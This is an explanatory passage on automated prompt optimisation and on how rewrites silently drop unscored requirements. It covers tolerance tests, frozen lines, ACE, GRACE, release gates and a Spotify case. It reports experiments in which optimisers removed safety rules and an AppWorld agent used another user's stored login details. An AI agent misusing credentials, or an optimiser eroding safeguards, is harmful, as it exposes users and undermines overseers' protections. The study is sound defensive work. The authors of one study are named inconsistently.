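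The same tolerance would be too generous for the visa reminder. If only ten of the 200 questions involved a foreign trip, a prompt could lose 40% of the reminders and still pass with a tolerance of four. The agency needs more trigger questions and a stricter limit. With a tolerance of one question and an average count of one, an unchanged prompt would fail 13% of the time, but a false alarm only requires another test. If the agency rejects a prompt only after it fails two independent tests, the false-alarm rate falls to about 1.7%.

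Small permitted losses can also add up. Five rewrites that each lose two points would all pass a two-point tolerance, yet together they lose ten. To prevent this, the developer can compare every candidate with the same reference prompt instead of the latest accepted one, or set a fixed minimum score. *SPEAR* (2026) describes an optimiser that offers such a minimum for a second metric and sets it automatically from the starting prompt. The optimiser also restores the best prompt so far if the main metric drops on the full dataset. In *MAS-Guard* (2026), an agent optimises prompts for detecting unsafe behaviour, and the false-positive rate must stay within a fixed limit of 1%. The agent can't change the code that calculates the score.

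### Freezing required lines

A developer can also stop the optimiser from editing certain lines. The simplest way is to store those lines separately and have a program add them to each candidate before testing it. The travel agency could let the optimiser rewrite the line about answering questions and keep the other five fixed.

In *SPLICE*, Acharya, Studans and colleagues (2026) describe an optimiser built at Amazon Web Services that divides a prompt into blocks, each of which the developer marks as editable or frozen. To test whether freezing was necessary, they added seven rules to a prompt for classifying the sentiment of short texts. One rule told the model to escalate any text that contained "film" or "movie" instead of classifying it. This rule applied to 26% of the examples, and obeying it lowered the score because the metric counted only correct classifications.

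One experiment compared optimising the prompt with the rules frozen against optimising three versions with editable rules, one of which included an instruction not to edit them. All three editable versions beat the frozen one by about 10 points on accuracy but lost by about 17 points on a measure that also took the rules into account. The instruction not to edit gave no real protection. The optimiser sacrificed only the escalation rule and left the other kinds of rule alone, which fits the earlier explanation that lines disappear when they lower the score.

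Freezing preserved the wording of the escalation rule in every candidate, but the model's compliance with it fell from 96.5% with the unoptimised prompt to 66.8% after optimisation. Changes to the surrounding text weakened the rule, and Acharya and colleagues don't know which edits were responsible. The test used one model and one dataset with three repetitions, and the rule conflicted directly with the score. A rule against promising refunds probably conflicts less with accurate fares, so it may hold up better, but the agency would still have to test it.

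Freezing can also limit how far the score can rise. Acharya and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the loss is at most

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\sum_{i \in \text{frozen}} G_i$$

Here $G_i$ is the largest gain available from rewriting frozen block $i$ alone. The number $\gamma$ is small if edits help much more in combination than separately. The paper gives no way to estimate $\gamma$, so a developer can't use the formula to calculate a figure. The formula still implies that freezing lowers the achievable score only slightly if changing the frozen lines would hardly raise the score and the gains don't depend much on combinations.

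### Making smaller edits

Freezing works for lines that the developer knows are important. Smaller edits can also protect lines whose importance nobody has noticed.

One option is to edit a single section at a time, as SPLICE does. The reviewer then has less to compare, and the edited section is the likely source of any new failure. The edit can still affect how the model follows the other sections.

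Asking the proposer for minimal changes more than halved the growth in prompt length for PrefPO, but a proposer can ignore the request. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that enforces limits in code. Before applying an edit, a program checks the number of changed instructions and added examples, and confirms that the prompt's declared output format has not changed. The system also undoes edits that lower the pass rate. It did so six times, including once when the rate had fallen from 88.9% to 33.3%.

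A more thorough approach is to store the prompt as separate items and add or change them individually. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) developed a system called ACE that does this to avoid two problems with full rewrites. The first is brevity bias, optimisers' tendency to produce short, generic prompts. The paper cites work on generating software tests in which repeated optimisation led to nearly identical instructions, such as a general request to create unit tests, without the details needed for a particular program.

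The other problem is context collapse, in which a model suddenly compresses a long prompt. Zhang and colleagues observed one case of it in Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier system that rewrites its collected advice after each task. They ran the system on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated apps such as email. After 60 steps, the advice was 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the advice to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent achieved with no advice.

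ACE divides the work between three roles, all played by the same language model in the main experiments:

1. The Generator attempts a task and notes which items in the prompt helped or misled it.
2. The Reflector studies the attempt and extracts lessons from it.
3. The Curator turns these lessons into a few new or revised items.

Ordinary code then merges the items into the prompt. Each item has an identifier and counts of how often it was marked helpful or harmful. The code also compares items by meaning and removes near-duplicates, either after every update or when the prompt becomes too long. No model rewrites the whole text, so an item keeps its exact wording unless an update or this clean-up changes it.

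These are the average scores with DeepSeek-V3.1:

| Benchmark | No optimisation | GEPA | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 42.4 | 46.4 | 59.4 |
| Financial analysis | 69.1 | 72.5 | 81.9 |
| Medical diagnosis | 75.2 | 76.4 | 90.2 |
| Database queries | 47.8 | 52.2 | 52.9 |

Much of the gain on AppWorld came from editing items separately. On its standard test set, the agent averaged 53.3 without ACE, 56.9 when ACE rewrote everything, and 70.3 when it updated items separately. ACE also took 82% less time than GEPA to optimise the AppWorld prompt, but the agent read more than twice as many input tokens per task. Caching can reduce the cost of those tokens.

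ACE depends on good feedback. When it updated the prompt during use without access to the correct answers, accuracy on one financial benchmark fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. Zhang and colleagues also say that short instructions often work better for some tasks, including HotpotQA.

The ACE experiments measured task success, not compliance with unscored requirements. Keeping instructions as separate items should make a proposer less likely to drop the visa line while editing the one on baggage. But the clean-up step can still remove the visa line if it looks like a duplicate or has rarely seemed useful, and a new item such as "answer in one sentence" can still contradict it. The agency could freeze its required lines and let ACE manage the rest.

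GRACE (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *No Loss, No Gain*) takes nearly the opposite approach to length. It accepts small improvements, then shortens the prompt when progress stops. The proposer receives three correct and three incorrect replies, with an instruction to fix the errors without losing what works. GRACE accepts the rewrite only if it raises the validation score. After five rejections in a row, GRACE asks the proposer to merge or remove redundant text and replace specific instructions with general ones.

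With DeepSeek-V3 as the task model, GRACE averaged 94.1% on five reasoning tasks, compared with 89.4% for the best of the other optimisers tested. It led by 4.4 points on biomedical tasks and 2.7 on general language tasks, and it needed at most 80 candidate prompts, while the others had about 300. For each method, Shi and colleagues tested the prompts with the highest validation scores and reported the best test result, so all these scores may be somewhat too high.

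The acceptance rule that Shi and colleagues call a gate checks only the target metric. The compression step is a bigger risk to unscored requirements, because its instructions say to generalise narrow conditional rules, and the visa reminder is one. The compressed prompt also replaces the current one without having to pass this gate. In their published example, which involves judging whether one statement follows from another, compression removed the mention of conditional clauses, presuppositions and references, and the score stayed at 94.6%. The scores in this example move in steps of 1.8 points, which suggests about 56 test items, so a loss affecting few of them could easily go unnoticed.

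The four ways of limiting a rewrite protect different things:

| Method | What it protects | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze required lines | Their exact wording | Other lines weaken or contradict them |
| Edit one section at a time | The wording of the other sections | The edited section loses a requirement |
| Ask for minimal changes | Nothing for certain | The proposer ignores the request |
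| Edit separate items | The wording of untouched items | Clean-up removes an item, or a new one contradicts it |

### Lines that back each other up

Even careful output tests can miss the loss of a line if another line does the same job. Liu and Long (2026) studied this in *Masked Erosion* with an AppWorld agent whose notes sometimes included another user's login details. Four safeguards discouraged the agent from using those details. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, two of the four were each enough alone, so deleting one had almost no visible effect while the other remained.

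In most of the experiments, a program proposed deleting one safeguard at a time, and a gate accepted or rejected each deletion. A gate that accepted any deletion that improved task success let through 48% of them on AppWorld, and five of six runs ended with an unprotected agent. When the gate required a statistically significant improvement, it let through 4%, and the agent stayed protected in all six runs.

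The significance test doesn't help when a safeguard actually lowers task success. In a second environment, So and colleagues made one safeguard lower task success by 15 points. All six runs kept the safeguard when the gate compared prompts on 20 tasks, but all six lost it with 40 tasks, because the larger sample made the gain from deleting it easier to detect. Adding test tasks therefore doesn't replace checking the requirement itself.

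Gates that checked directly for misuse did better, but they still let backup safeguards disappear. One resulting prompt led to misuse in 2.5% of runs with DeepSeek and in 57.5% with the weaker Qwen3-30B. Three ordinary GEPA runs kept every credential rule word for word, but two of them changed the note template to tell the agent to log in with the stored details. These two prompts caused no misuse with DeepSeek. With Qwen3-30B, one led to misuse in two of 40 runs and the other in five of 40, compared with none in 80 for the original prompt.

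Qwen3-30B solved only about 5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks, so few developers would switch this agent to it. Two stronger models had misuse rates of at most 5% with the first prompt. The results are still a reason to repeat the tests whenever the model changes, even if the prompt stays the same.

For the most serious requirements, a developer can remove the related lines from the candidate prompt one at a time and check that the remaining ones still prevent the failure. A gate built this way by So and colleagues kept all six AppWorld runs protected with no loss of task success. In the second environment, where safeguards were burdensome, it lowered task success by 35 points.

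### The release decision

The developer can now decide what to do with a candidate. The test should use the product's own output limit and parser, and questions that the optimiser hasn't used. The decision could go as follows:

1. **Accept** the prompt if the gain holds on these questions, every requirement is within its tolerance and the new lines don't forbid anything customers need.
2. **Restore a line and retest** if a requirement fails. This can also mean removing a line that the optimiser added. The retest has to cover the whole prompt, including accuracy, because the restored line may cause other failures or cancel the gain.
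3. **Enforce the requirement in code** if the prompt can't do it reliably and a program can. The requirement then no longer depends on the wording of the prompt.
4. **Reject** the prompt if a serious failure remains or the repairs have used up the gain. The old prompt stays in use.

Suppose the agency's new prompt raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, but it breaks several requirements. The agency might respond like this:

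| Test result | Response |
|---|---|
| The visa reminder appears in 9 of 20 relevant replies, down from 19 | Remove "Answer in one sentence" and retest |
| 30% of replies have text before the JSON object | Make the website's parser skip it, and check that replies fit the output limit |
| Some prices still lack a currency after a retest | Have the website add the currency from the booking data |
| Two replies promise a refund | Restore the old refund line, and hold back any reply that a separate check flags |

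If the refund promises continue and the separate check misses some of them, the agency should reject the prompt despite its higher accuracy. Code can easily add a visa notice to every foreign booking, but it can't reliably recognise every way of promising a refund. Forcing the model to output only JSON might prevent the reasoning that made its answers more accurate, so this change also needs a retest.

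The developer should save a record of each release, including at least the full prompt, the exact model version, the output limit, the parser, the test questions, the results and the reason for accepting each dropped or narrowed line. If a customer complains three months later, the agency can use the record to find out whether the prompt, the model or something else has changed, and can go back to a working combination.

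A change to any of these parts calls for a new test, even if the prompt is unchanged. Model updates can change how well a model meets requirements, especially those that the prompt no longer states. Lowering the output limit can cut off replies that used to fit, and raising it can change which prompt is best, as it did in Han and Kim's study.

### An example from Spotify

Spotify uses many of these steps in a system that writes short descriptions of its users' listening tastes. *Textual User Taste* (Fazelnia, Gigioli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system serves millions of people. Users can read their descriptions, and other Spotify systems use them too, so a change to the prompt can affect several products.

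Fazelnia and colleagues first wrote seven versions of the prompt by hand, then tried two ways of shortening it. MIPROv2, combined with a DSPy tool that selects worked examples, produced a prompt of about 2,000 tokens, a third of the length of the best handwritten one. It averaged 80.2% across their quality measures. They don't give the handwritten prompt's average, so we can't tell how much quality the shorter prompt gained or lost.

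They also used LLMLingua, a program that deletes words carrying little information. They had it preserve the instructions on output format and safety.

| Prompt | Tokens | Factual accuracy, out of 10 | Valid output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | About 6,800 | 8.66 | 100% |
| Compressed 2 times | 3,428 | 8.61 | 100% |
| Compressed 4 times | 1,803 | 7.80 | 73.1% |
| Compressed 8 times | 1,202 | 3.31 | 16.5% |

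Halving the prompt did little harm, but with stronger compression many outputs became invalid even though the format instructions were still there.

Spotify treats the results of both methods only as candidates. Seven language-model judges rate the profiles on qualities such as factual accuracy, coverage and safety. Other tests measure whether the profiles improve recommendations and search. The team also wrote roughly 50 difficult cases, including empty profiles, accounts shared by several people, and user notes that contradict the listening history.

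The prompt and model share a version number, and the team evaluates each new version before release and monitors it afterwards. Separate safeguards filter users' notes before generation and check the finished profiles for problems such as personal information or guesses about protected characteristics. These safeguards don't depend on the prompt, so they would still run if an optimiser removed the corresponding instructions.
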